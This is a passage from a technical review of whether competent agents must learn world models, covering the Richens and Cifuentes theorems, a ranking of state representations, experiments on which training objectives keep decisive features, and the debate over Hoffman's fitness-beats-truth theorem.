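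Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked because the average failure rate was low. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04 or less. They found that the error was inversely proportional to the square root of that depth, which is the relationship the theorem predicts for the worst case. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which can do very well at most goals and fail completely at a few.

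However, each agent in the experiment built an explicit model from its data and planned with it, so the experiment does not test whether competence produces a model. It does show that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, because the extraction procedure had no access to the agent's model. Testing the selection argument would require agents trained without any model, and later work on trained networks comes closer to this.

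### Agents with only immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. A better method would not fix this, because Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal any transition probability if its goals concern only the state right after its first action.

Suppose a robot has one step to pick up a cup and can use either of two grips. If the grips are equally reliable, either choice is optimal, whether they succeed 1% of the time or 99%, so the robot's choice doesn't narrow down the probability of success. The choice can show that one grip is at least as good as the other, but an agent can know which of two actions is better without knowing how good either is.

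This fits Kirsh's point that in some tasks an agent can choose each action from the present scene. It also limits what the theorem can prove against Brooks, whose robot Herbert had one built-in errand and took no new goals. The theorem applies to an agent that accepts a wide range of multi-step goals, which is what Konidaris expected of a general-purpose robot.

### Randomness, hidden states and fewer goals

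The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the robot picks an arm at random, raising each half the time, it gets at least half the best possible chance of success for every k without learning P, and its choices contain no information about the cup. Cifuentes rules out this strategy by requiring a failure rate below 0.5. With a rate of 0.05, ten tries and P = 0.3, the robot can still hedge a little, but it must choose "more than 2" at least 87% of the time when k is 2, and "at most 3" at least 89% of the time when k is 3. The experimenter can therefore read the switch from the arm that the robot raises more often.

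The price is a looser bound. With m tries, the error is at most

√( 2P(1−P)·L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1−δ) / (1−2δ) )

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and 50 tries, which corresponds to a depth of 101, this gives 0.11 instead of 0.066.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent receives only observations, even if every state produces the same observation. This is possible because the goals set no time limit. A blind robot cannot tell whether it is holding a cup, but if it moves at random it will eventually reach the starting position and attempt the grip, and each attempt succeeds with probability P whether or not the robot notices. Once it has raised an arm, random movement is as good as any other strategy. The robot needs the knowledge that the procedure extracts only for its first action, when it has to judge which option is more likely.

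Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, a robot that always received the same observation could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. He adds that the result might be false if the agent were rewarded for finishing quickly.

These caveats matter more than the theorem for the question of representation. The extension does not show that an agent with a camera must learn to recover the state from its images. To handle the goals in the proof, an agent needs accurate probabilities for how the world works, but it does not need to know the world's present state.

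A third result in the paper makes the competence requirement easier to satisfy. The original goals are complicated because "at most 3 successes in 10 tries" covers every order in which the successes could come. Ten tries allow 1,024 sequences of successes and failures, and 50 allow about 10^15. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as one success or s failures in a row. If the chance of success, P, is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (a chance of 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices are enough to infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

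For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the general bound in the original theorem. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment, with weaker guarantees. The improvement helps the selection argument, since training is more likely to produce an agent good at a few simple goals than one good at all of them.

### Coping with a changed world

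An agent may also have to cope with changes to its environment while its goal stays the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that can do this must know what causes what.

Suppose a robot sorts clean cups from dirty ones by looking for brown marks, which usually go together with dirt. Its owner then buys cups with a painted brown pattern. If dirt causes marks, the pattern is not evidence of dirt, and the robot should judge these cups by how common dirty cups are. If marks caused dirt, the painted cups would be more likely to be dirty. The robot's earlier records could be identical in both cases. To respond correctly to every such change, the robot needs to know the direction of the causal link.

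In the formal version, the environment is a set of variables connected by a causal graph, and the agent makes one decision. Richens and Everitt change the variables, for example by fixing their values or shifting them by a constant, and also mix several changes at random. They assume that the agent makes a good decision after every such change. To prove the result, they vary the mixture until the agent's decision changes and calculate the probabilities from the points where this happens. If the agent is optimal, this reveals the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent's expected utility is a small amount δ below the best possible, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the method may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after these changes.

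The theorem applies to "almost all" environments. In the exceptions, the probabilities happen to balance so exactly that a variable has no effect on the agent's average utility. One example is a variable that affects only the spread of another variable, not its average. The best decision is the same whatever the first variable's value, so the agent has no reason to learn about it.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers a robot that labels cups but not one that moves them. The idealised agent also knows which change has occurred, whereas a real robot would have to notice the painted pattern itself. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which actions affect what happens later.

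Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If marks and dirt change in the same time step, an agent can predict both perfectly from the previous state without knowing which causes the other. Those predictions are enough to plan for any goal in the old kitchen, but not to predict what will happen with painted cups.

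### From information to representation

The 2025 theorem shows that the policy of any sufficiently general agent contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues say that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. They also distinguish it from older representation theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, whereas the new theorem concerns the environment's actual probabilities. In a variant of the theorem, the agent only has to do well according to its own model, and the procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

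A robot that looked up every action in a complete table, with an entry for each goal and history, would meet the theorem's standard of competence, and an experimenter could extract accurate transition probabilities from its choices. The table contains a world model in the broad sense, even though the robot has no learned representation. The theorem therefore shows that general goal-directed competence logically requires a world model, but not that it requires representation learning. Only the practical argument that nobody could build such a table rules this robot out.

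The theorem also takes the states as given. For a robot with a camera, much of the difficulty is in getting from millions of pixel values to facts such as the position of a cup, and the theorem assumes this has already been done. Treating each camera image as a state would not help, because a single image does not determine the probabilities of what comes next. The goals are also phrased in terms of states, so someone has already decided which facts about the kitchen matter.

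The extracted model is so complete because the theorem covers goals about any state, including the position of a ceiling fan that has nothing to do with cups. If a robot only receives goals about cups, its competence is no evidence that it can predict the fan's position. Grimm and colleagues showed the same pattern for value equivalence. So the theorem better supports learning a full model in an agent that must handle any goal than in one with a narrow job.

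Richens and colleagues argue from their theorem that since a general agent can't avoid learning a world model, developers have less reason to prefer model-free training, in which the agent has no separate model, and more reason to build an explicit one. The case for model-free training is weaker if its appeal was that it avoided the need to model the world. But whether developers have more reason to build an explicit model depends on which method learns the model more efficiently, and the theorem doesn't establish that. Model-free training could be a good way to acquire an implicit model.

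*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses what an agent has to keep in memory when it cannot see the full state. Its "selection theorems" assume low average regret, so they apply even to agents that fail at some tasks, and they also cover agents that act at random. The theorems imply that an agent that performs well has an approximate model of how actions change the world if it sees the full state, and a predictive state and a memory resembling a belief state if it does not. The paper also finds that tasks which fall into separate blocks lead to separate modules of information, which is closer to Brooks's picture of several partial models than to a single central description.

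*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* similarly shifts from the mapping between tasks and policies to the mapping between histories and memory. An encoder also maps from histories, so results of this kind come closer to the claim that agents need representations. If a kettle hides the cup and the robot's next order may concern it, the robot's memory must depend on where the cup was when the kettle covered it.

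## Which features each training objective keeps

Theorems about competent agents identify information that an agent must have, such as the position of a cup behind a kettle, but not which training objective would supply it. A designer who wants a robot to remember the cup and ignore the ceiling fan must still choose among reconstruction, latent prediction, reward and combinations of them. Theorists have worked out which kinds of representation contain the information found in other kinds, and experimenters have trained similar agents with different objectives and compared the results.

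### A ranking of representations

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) ranks representations by what an agent could predict from them. Let φ be the encoder, h the history, a the next action and r the reward that follows. A prime marks the next time step, so o′ is the next observation, h′ is the history including o′, and z′ = φ(h′) is the next latent state. Q*(h, a) is the total discounted reward expected from taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on.

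The main levels, from weakest to strongest, are sufficient for predicting:

- value: if φ(h₁) = φ(h₂), then Q*(h₁, a) = Q*(h₂, a) for every action a
- reward and the next latent state: E[r | h, a] = R(φ(h), a) and P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | φ(h), a)
- reward and the next observation: E[r | h, a] = R(φ(h), a), P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | φ(h), a) and φ(h′) = ψ(φ(h), a, o′)

A value-sufficient representation never merges two histories if some action is worth more after one than after the other. A latent-predictive representation lets the agent compute the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state as well as it could from the full history. An observation-predictive representation does the same for the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The agent must also be able to update this last representation using some function ψ of the old latent state, the action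 and the new observation.

This updating condition matters when something is hidden. Suppose a robot has seen which of two bowls covers a cup, and lifting a bowl takes two steps. The next image will look the same whichever bowl covers the cup, so the robot can predict it without remembering where the cup is. The image after that will depend on the cup's location, and the robot can predict it from an updated latent state only if the current state already contains that location.

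An observation-predictive representation is always latent-predictive too. Given the latent state and an action, the agent knows the probability of each next observation, and ψ maps each of those observations to one next latent state. The probability of a next latent state is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the observations that lead to it.

A latent-predictive representation is also value-sufficient. The condition that defines it is Hutter's exact condition for grouping histories without loss, written in different notation, so his proof applies.

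Neither implication holds in reverse. A representation of the cup and the robot's arm can be latent-predictive without including the ceiling fan, because the fan affects neither the reward nor the cup. But the robot could not predict the next image from that representation. A value-sufficient representation can fail to be latent-predictive because different sequences of rewards can have the same discounted total. Suppose that in one room every action earns 0.9 and ends the task, while in another every action earns 0 and leads to a final step that earns 1. With γ at 0.9, both rooms have a value of 0.9. An encoder can therefore map both rooms to one latent state without losing value information, but that state does not determine whether the next reward is 0.9 or 0.

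Ni and colleagues also define a weaker level, which is sufficient only for choosing the best action. The assembly-line inspector's latent states, "accept" and "reject", are at this level.

This ranking includes latent prediction only in combination with reward or value, because a constant encoder, which maps every history to the same latent state, satisfies the latent prediction condition. The next latent state is then certain, so knowing the full history cannot improve the prediction. The reward condition rules out this encoder if some action has different expected rewards after different histories.

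The agent does not need a separate reward predictor to get this protection. If its encoder supports accurate values and satisfies the latent-prediction condition, the expected reward follows by subtraction:

R(z, a) = Q*(z, a) − γ·E[maxₐ′ Q*(z′, a′)]

In the room where the reward comes late, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is correct. Therefore, if an agent uses the same encoder to learn values and predict latent states, and succeeds at both, its representation will be latent-predictive.

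The proof concerns encoders that meet the conditions exactly, which training may not produce. Ni and colleagues show that stop-gradients help. For a linear encoder and a linear predictor that stays at its best fit, they prove that training on latent prediction alone with a stop-gradient leaves the matrix φᵀφ at its starting value, so features that begin independent cannot all shrink to a constant. This second proof doesn't cover neural networks, but they found a similar pattern in simulated walking robots with a latent state of 50 numbers. Without a stop-gradient, the latent states lost many of their independent dimensions and the robots earned less reward.

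In the ranking, Ni and colleagues put methods that reconstruct observations from a belief-like latent state, such as Dreamer, at the observation-predictive level. They list MuZero's level as unknown. MuZero's loss does not require the latent state the model predicts to match the one it later encodes.

### Distractors and rare rewards

A stronger representation contains more information, but the agent also has more to learn. Ni and colleagues measured the effect of this extra learning by training the same reinforcement learning algorithm with three objectives: value alone, value with latent prediction, and value with observation prediction. Only the extra prediction changed, so differences in performance come from the representation and not from how the agent chose its actions.

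In one set of tests, researchers added between 16 and 256 distractors, random numbers irrelevant to the task, to the state of simulated robots. As the number of distractors grew, the agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than those that predicted latent states, as one would expect if predicting noise wastes effort. More surprisingly, the agents that learned from value alone did worse than either. Their objective didn't require them to predict the distractors, but evidently that wasn't enough to make them learn to ignore the noise. With 128 distractors, all the methods did badly at controlling a four-legged robot.

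In 20 small grid-world tasks, the order of the two predictive methods reversed, with observation prediction giving the best average results, followed by latent prediction and then value alone. The agent saw only part of the grid and received a reward only when it completed the task. The observations were clean, deterministic and only 147 numbers long, so predicting them was easy and provided feedback that the reward did not.

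Based on these results, Ni and colleagues recommend latent prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards. The advice is plausible but doesn't cover a robot with a camera in a cluttered kitchen, where rewards are rare and observations are noisy. None of the experiments used camera images. Every agent also learned from reward, so the experiments don't show what an encoder keeps when it learns from prediction alone.

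### An unpredictable feature that decides the best action

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests that question in a controlled setting. The study sorts features by whether the agent controls them and whether the best action depends on them. The difficult features are exogenous but control-relevant. For example, a robot can't change the signal lamp that indicates which table to serve, but its best action depends on the lamp.

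In the main environment, the encoder receives 12-by-12-pixel grey images. A 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the background is a wave pattern that shifts predictably from step to step. In the difficult case, a new coin flip sets the bit at every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 if it doesn't. This resembles the earlier example of a coin and a ceiling fan filmed by the same camera, except that the latent state has plenty of room for both.

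Pendharkar trained identical encoders with six objectives, using 20,000 recorded steps and a latent state of 128 numbers. Reconstruction trains the encoder to rebuild the image. Plain latent prediction doesn't use the action, while an action-conditioned version takes it as an input. A controllability-based version adds a term for recovering the action, and an inverse-dynamics objective trains the encoder to infer the action that led from one latent state to the next. The reward-grounded version adds reward to latent prediction. Pendharkar also trained a seventh encoder directly on the correct bits as a reference.

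After training, Pendharkar tested whether a linear probe could read the bit from each frozen encoder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and Pendharkar counted a feature as retained if the probe's accuracy was 0.75 or above. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Training objective | Controlled, relevant | Controlled, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant | Exogenous, irrelevant |
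|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informed actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Reward-grounded | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Supervised reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

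Reconstruction kept every feature, including the useless ones, while the reward-grounded encoder kept exactly the relevant ones. Encoders trained by latent prediction without reward kept almost no information about the exogenous, relevant bit. In Pendharkar's separate comparison on this difficult case, plain latent prediction had an accuracy of 0.51.

The inverse-dynamics row is easy to misread because its data came from an agent that usually took the correct action. The exogenous, relevant bit could usually be inferred from that action, so the actions served as labels for it. With random actions, accuracy on that bit fell to 0.52.

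Collapse does not explain these failures. In the main environment, the encoders that dropped the bit still produced latent vectors with an effective rank of 38 to 42, meaning they varied in roughly 40 independent directions. Increasing the size of the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy for latent prediction only from 0.51 to 0.56. For the reward-grounded encoder, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to 512 numbers and fell to 0.91 at 1,024, a drop that Pendharkar attributes to too little training for that size.

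Under bisimulation, an encoder should keep the bit because its two values lead to rewards that differ by 1. The current flip doesn't affect later ones, so the distance between the two states is 1 + γ × 0 = 1. Pendharkar compared this prediction with the separation between the latent vectors for the two values in one training run, which was 0.105 with latent prediction and about 2.0 with reconstruction. These separations are on a different scale from the bisimulation distance, but they show that latent prediction almost erased a distinction that mattered for reward.

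According to Pendharkar, latent prediction drops the bit because nobody can predict the next flip. Results from a second environment support this explanation. Latent prediction retained the bit perfectly when it never changed, but the probe's accuracy averaged only 0.61 when the bit was a coin flip.

The full table shows, however, that unpredictability can't be the only cause. When the agent controlled the bit, its action switched the bit, so a predictor that received the action had enough information to forecast the bit's value. The action-conditioned encoder still scored 0.51. In the introduction, Pendharkar calls the controlled and relevant case trivial and claims that every objective keeps such a feature, but these results contradict that claim. The background may already have given the encoders enough variation to satisfy both the prediction loss and the penalty against collapse, leaving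 little pressure to encode a small patch.

The experiment also shows a difference between reconstructing the current image and predicting the next one. Reconstruction keeps a fair coin's current value because it is visible now. An encoder trained only to predict the next image would have no reason to keep that value, because it doesn't help predict the next image. In the ranking by Ni and colleagues, the reward condition is what keeps such a feature at the latent-predictive and observation-predictive levels.

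Adding reward labels to a small share of the data was enough to recover the bit. Probe accuracy reached 0.72 with labels on 1% of the steps, 0.77 with 2% (about 400 steps), just passing the threshold, and 1.00 with 5%. But the reward in this environment is an unusually good label. If the agent chooses 1 and earns nothing, the bit must be 0, so the outcome of every action reveals the bit. A robot that receives its reward 100 steps after seeing a signal lamp would learn far less from each labelled step.

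Pendharkar presents the work as showing that this failure can happen, not how often it does. The single-author study used small synthetic images and three training runs per condition, and its probes measured what the encoders retained, not how well an agent could act. The main result held in a grid world with a similar hidden bit, although two of the methods that used actions averaged about 0.6 and varied widely between runs. Whether large video models have the same weakness remains untested.

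### Reconstruction and reward in working agents

Dreamer learns from both reconstruction and reward, so researchers can switch off either signal to see how much the agent depends on it. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) did this for the third version, DreamerV3, on 14 tasks. They stopped errors in predicting reward and value from adjusting the features in one condition, and errors in reconstructing observations from doing so in the other. In both conditions, both kinds of predictor kept learning from the features they received, and the policy still learned from reward.

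Blocking the reconstruction errors hurt average performance much more. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Dreamer relies mainly on the part of its training that doesn't depend on the task. This is good evidence against the view that reward alone should shape the features of such an agent. It is weaker evidence that reconstruction selects the right features, because an average over 14 tasks can hide poor performance on a task where success depends on one small detail. The result may also be partly due to images providing much more feedback than rewards.

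Dreamer can also keep some unpredictable detail. Part of its loss makes each latent state easier to predict from the previous one, and in earlier versions the right weight for this part depended on the scene. Complex scenes needed a high weight to remove irrelevant detail, while simple graphics needed a low one because single pixels could matter. Hafner and colleagues solved this by using a low weight and no longer penalizing the unpredictable content of a latent state once it falls below about 1.44 bits per step. A fair coin flip contains 1 bit, so Dreamer's encoder could keep Pendharkar's coin without penalty if everything else in the scene were predictable.

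Reconstruction can still lose a feature that occupies few pixels. *FOCUS*, a study of world models that represent objects separately for robotic manipulation, compared its reconstructions with Dreamer's and found that Dreamer often blurred small objects that contrasted poorly with the background, such as a can and a banana. In Pendharkar's images, the patch made up 9 of 144 pixels, or about 6%. A cup that fills 1% of a camera image would be a harder test, so reconstruction's perfect score on Pendharkar's images may not carry over to real scenes.

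An agent can also replace reconstruction with another dense training signal. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, removed the image decoder from Dreamer and trained the agent to predict the encoder's output for the next image. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, uses a transformer to make this prediction from the sequence of earlier latent states and actions. The added loss is

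Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ·Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch of examples, between coordinate i of the prediction and coordinate j of the actual output. The first sum rewards predictions that vary with the truth, which a constant can't do. The second penalises coordinates that duplicate each other, which guards against dimensional collapse.

Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four navigation tasks in three-dimensional rooms, where it had to remember things it could no longer see. It earned more reward on all four than DreamerV3 and two agents without decoders, with the same model size and amount of experience. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the transformer or had the agent match the encoder's output for the current image instead of the next one. On simpler tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, NE-Dreamer roughly matched DreamerV3.

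A separate decoder trained on the finished latent states showed that NE-Dreamer's states represented important objects consistently over time, whereas Dreamer's sometimes lost an object from one step to the next, although the room had not changed. Reconstructing the current image does less to train an encoder to retain an object once it leaves the view.

These results are compatible with the DreamerV3 ablation. Removing reconstruction is harmful if nothing replaces it, but another prediction that gives feedback at every step can take its place. NE-Dreamer also learns to predict reward, so the study doesn't show that next-embedding prediction alone would preserve a decisive coin flip. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether it can match reconstruction in tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

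### Features the agent can influence

Another way to choose features without reward is to keep those that reveal what the agent's actions do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, trained an encoder to predict the next latent state and a decoder to work out the action from the change between two consecutive latent states:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

Here âₜ is the decoder's prediction of the action, which depends only on zₜ₊₁ − zₜ. If the encoder were constant, this difference would always be zero, and the decoder could not distinguish between actions. The action term therefore guards against collapse. It also pushes the results of different actions apart in latent space, which helps a planner compare them.

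Zhang and colleagues compared this method with LeWorldModel, whose penalty spreads latent vectors into a Gaussian cloud. With this method, planning success rose from LeWorldModel's 75% to 100% for moving between two rooms, from 85% to 89% for pushing a block, and from 64% to 79% for moving a cube with a gripper. The difference on a fourth task, reaching a target with a simple arm, was under two percentage points. Every task required the agent to put something it controls in a particular place, so the results don't show whether the encoder keeps relevant features the agent can't control. For example, the action term doesn't require the encoder to keep information about a signal lamp whose colour has no effect on how the arm moves.

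Empowerment-based methods, which train an agent to gain as much influence over its future as possible, can keep some features outside the agent's control. Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts, with

P(s′ | s, a) = P(y′ | y, w, a) · P(w′ | w) · P(e′ | e)

The agent can change y, such as the cup's position. It can't change w, such as whether someone else has locked a cupboard, but w affects what the agent's actions do to y. The agent also can't change e, which includes the ceiling fan, and e has no effect on y.

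Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one way of maximising empowerment ignores e, because e carries no information about which skill the agent is using and reacting to it can't widen the range of outcomes for y and w. Other solutions may still depend on e, so to prove that the learned features leave it out, they also assume that the policy and the encoders use no more information than necessary.

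The "control-relevant" variables y and w are defined without reference to reward. A lamp that indicates which table a robot should serve doesn't change what the robot can do, so it belongs in e along with the fan. So does Pendharkar's exogenous bit, which determines only the reward. An encoder that met the proof's conditions would discard both. The guarantee that the features suffice for new tasks therefore applies only to rewards that depend on y and w.

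The answer for w is less certain. The encoder for starting states can tell a locked cupboard from an unlocked one, just as it can tell the locked door from the open one. But Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in some environments even their two encoders together fail to capture every part of y and w. They also show that the encoder for later states captures everything if y and w change deterministically and, for any two combinations of y and w, the agent can reach both from some common start in n steps.

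If w changes deterministically and the agent can't affect it, the second condition holds only if w has a single value. The starting point and the number of steps determine w, so the agent can't reach two different values of w from the same start in the same number of steps. The positive result therefore doesn't cover a lock that is sometimes open and sometimes closed.

Their experiments mostly tested whether the method ignores noise. They added Gaussian noise that changed gradually over time to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen scene. The kitchen was shown in 64-by-64-pixel images, and its noise was a 10-by-10 block of colour values. The learned features varied at least about 1,000 times more with the real state than with the noise, which fits the higher rewards agents earned using them. In the maze, a linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. But the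 agent controls its position, and the added noise was irrelevant, so neither test included a feature like the lock or the lamp.

Other distractor tests have given less consistent results. According to Pendharkar, 2020 work found that encoders trained to match bisimulation distances were much more robust to irrelevant distractors than those trained by reconstruction. But Bastankhah and colleagues found that a bisimulation method they tested responded to noise that was correlated over time. They attribute this to the method's reliance on a learned predictor of the next latent state.

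They also tested AC-State, a method that infers actions from pairs of states, and found that its features contained noise if the policy that collected the data partly responded to noise. Similarly, Pendharkar's inverse-dynamics encoder kept the decisive bit only when the recorded actions depended on it. In both cases, the features reflect what the data-collecting agent responded to. This is useful when the recordings come from a competent person who obeys the signal lamp, but a problem when they come from an agent with bad habits.

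### Matching the objective to the task

Kim argues that a latent state should keep the information its purpose requires, and that preserving more doesn't by itself make it better. The evidence supports this, but it also shows that an objective can discard something essential when the designer has misjudged the purpose.

Reconstruction is the safest choice when nobody knows which visible feature will matter, as long as the important objects are large enough to affect the error. It also suits clean scenes with rare rewards. Latent prediction is better when observations contain a lot of unpredictable noise. If an unpredictable signal could decide the best action, though, the designer should add reward or labels for that signal, even if they cover only part of the data. Reward should carry more weight in training when the task is fixed and rewards are frequent. Methods based on controllability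 or empowerment suit navigation and manipulation tasks where the agent can bring about every goal, but they are a poor choice for a robot that has to follow signals it does not control.

No study has compared all these objectives under the same conditions in a realistic setting. Ni and colleagues held the learning algorithm constant but did not use images. Pendharkar held the encoder constant but did not train a policy. Bredis and colleagues used images and matched model sizes but did not isolate an exogenous, control-relevant feature. A better test would use the same camera recordings for every method, showing a kitchen with a cup, a fan, a lock and a signal lamp. Researchers could then probe each encoder for all four, train a policy on its features, and measure the policy's reward. They would also need to vary the lamp's size in the image and the delay before the reward, because the existing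 results for reconstruction and reward grounding come from conditions that made the decisive feature easy to see or label.

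## Whether useful features are accurate ones

An encoder can keep a feature because it is useful, even if the feature carries little information about the world. Suppose a robot serves coffee and gets the most reward for a cup that is neither nearly empty nor about to spill. It could do this job with one feature that is high for a half-full cup and low for all others, but it then couldn't tell an empty cup from a brimming one. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution has given people this kind of perception. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues explain his "interface theory", which compares perception to a computer's desktop. Icons help people manage their files but don't show how the hard drive stores them. On this theory, even space and time may have little basis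 in external reality.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, a group that includes Hoffman, prove a formal version of the argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). An animal has to choose between foods. Each food is of some true kind w, produces a sensation x, and has a payoff f(w), which is what eating it adds to the animal's evolutionary fitness. The theorem compares two strategies:

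- Truth: for each sensation, find the most probable kind of food, then choose the sensation whose most probable food has the highest payoff
- Fitness-only: for each sensation, average the payoffs of all the kinds of food it could come from, weighted by their probabilities, then choose the sensation with the highest average

In their numerical example, there are three kinds of food and two sensations, A and B. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

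| Kind of food | Payoff | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

A Truth animal takes A to be food 2 and B to be food 3, so it chooses A and gains 5 on average. A Fitness-only animal chooses B and gains 6.6, because B is more likely to come from the rare food worth 20.

With n possible sensations, the theorem gives a probability of at least (n−3)/(n−1), across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction. This minimum is 1/3 with 4 sensations and 0.98 with 100. The proof starts from the fact that Fitness-only, by definition, maximises average payoff. Truth can therefore avoid losing only if both strategies rank the same sensation highest, and Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at 2/(n−1).

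That count assumes the two favourites are unrelated. Prakash and colleagues let payoffs vary arbitrarily between states of the world, but in many real cases similar states have similar payoffs. If a sensation also leaves only a few similar states possible, the payoff of the most probable one will be close to the average, and the two strategies will usually agree. The figure of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of how often accurate perception would lose in nature.

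A more important limit is that both animals receive the same sensations from the same foods. In effect they share an encoder, and the theorem compares two ways of using its output. Calculating the averages requires the probability of every possible kind of food, which amounts to a belief state, although animals could also evolve with the averages built in. Truth keeps only the single best guess. The theorem shows that acting on a best guess can be worse than acting on all the probabilities, but it doesn't show that inaccurate features beat accurate ones.

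### A resource that is best at a middling amount

Better evidence for Hoffman's view comes from simulations in which the mapping from the world to sensations evolves. Most of these simulations involve resources that an animal can have too much of. Prakash and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because an animal must keep its levels of water, salt and oxygen within limits.

Berke and colleagues give the example of a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty pools. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, and laying eggs at each level has the following payoffs, which Berke and colleagues use to illustrate their method:

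0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

Each frog can perceive only two colours. The first sees quantity, so levels 1 to 5 look red and levels 6 to 11 look green. The second sees payoff, so levels 4 to 8 look green and the rest look red. Green pools are the better choice for both frogs, but their average payoff is 11 for the first and 17.6 for the second. If each frog chooses between two random pools, the first gains 10.7 on average, barely above the 10.2 it would get by choosing blindly, while the second gains 13.9. The second frog will leave more offspring, although it can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

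Now suppose the frogs also eat larvae that live in fresh water, so that pools at levels 1 to 5 are worth 20 to a hungry frog and the rest are worth nothing. When both colours are available, the average payoffs are as follows.

| What the frog sees | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of salt | 11 | 20 | 15.5 |
| Payoff for eggs | 17.6 | 10 | 13.8 |

The frog that sees quantity now does better overall. It is still worse at laying eggs, but its features are somewhat useful for both goals.

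### Fixed perception and changing goals

Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution with 11 levels and two colours. They counted a colouring as accurate if one colour covered all the lower levels and the other all the higher ones. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random colourings. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices among 2 to 11 resources, each with a payoff curve that represented the current goal. The agent knew the goal and chose whichever colour had the higher average payoff for it, but its colouring stayed fixed for life. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each colour in an inherited colouring had a 0.1% chance of flipping.

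After 1,500 generations, an accurate colouring was the most common one in 8% of simulations with a single goal. The share rose to 12% with five goals, passed half with 200, and reached 97% with 2,000. Accuracy may have required so many goals only because many of the randomly drawn goals were nearly alike. In a second set of simulations with only two goals, an accurate colouring was the most common one about 10% of the time when the two payoff curves almost coincided, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

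The simulations were not set up to favour accuracy. About 99% of possible colourings are inaccurate, so most mutations lead away from accuracy. Berke and colleagues also excluded payoff curves that only rise or only fall, because for those a colouring based on payoff is automatically accurate. However, their standard of accuracy is low. A colouring that separates the two lowest levels from the other nine counts as accurate, although it reveals little about most of the scale.

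The result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. Psychologists disagree about whether people's goals alter what they see, and Berke and colleagues state that their argument assumes goals do not. In a robot, the designer chooses whether perception depends on the goal. An encoder that receives the goal as an input could compute a different feature for each goal, which would largely remove the pressure towards accuracy.

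In a preprint of their paper, Prakash and colleagues had argued that the theorem still applies when goals change, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. This is true, but it doesn't answer Berke and colleagues, whose agents all follow the Fitness-only strategy. Each agent chooses the colour with the highest average payoff, and the agents differ only in their colourings. The theorem can therefore hold at every moment of a simulation in which accurate features win. According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Manish Singh acknowledged in 2012 that organisms may have several fitness functions. The two saw no principled reason why this would favour accuracy, but left the question open until someone had modelled it.

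### Do different networks learn the same features?

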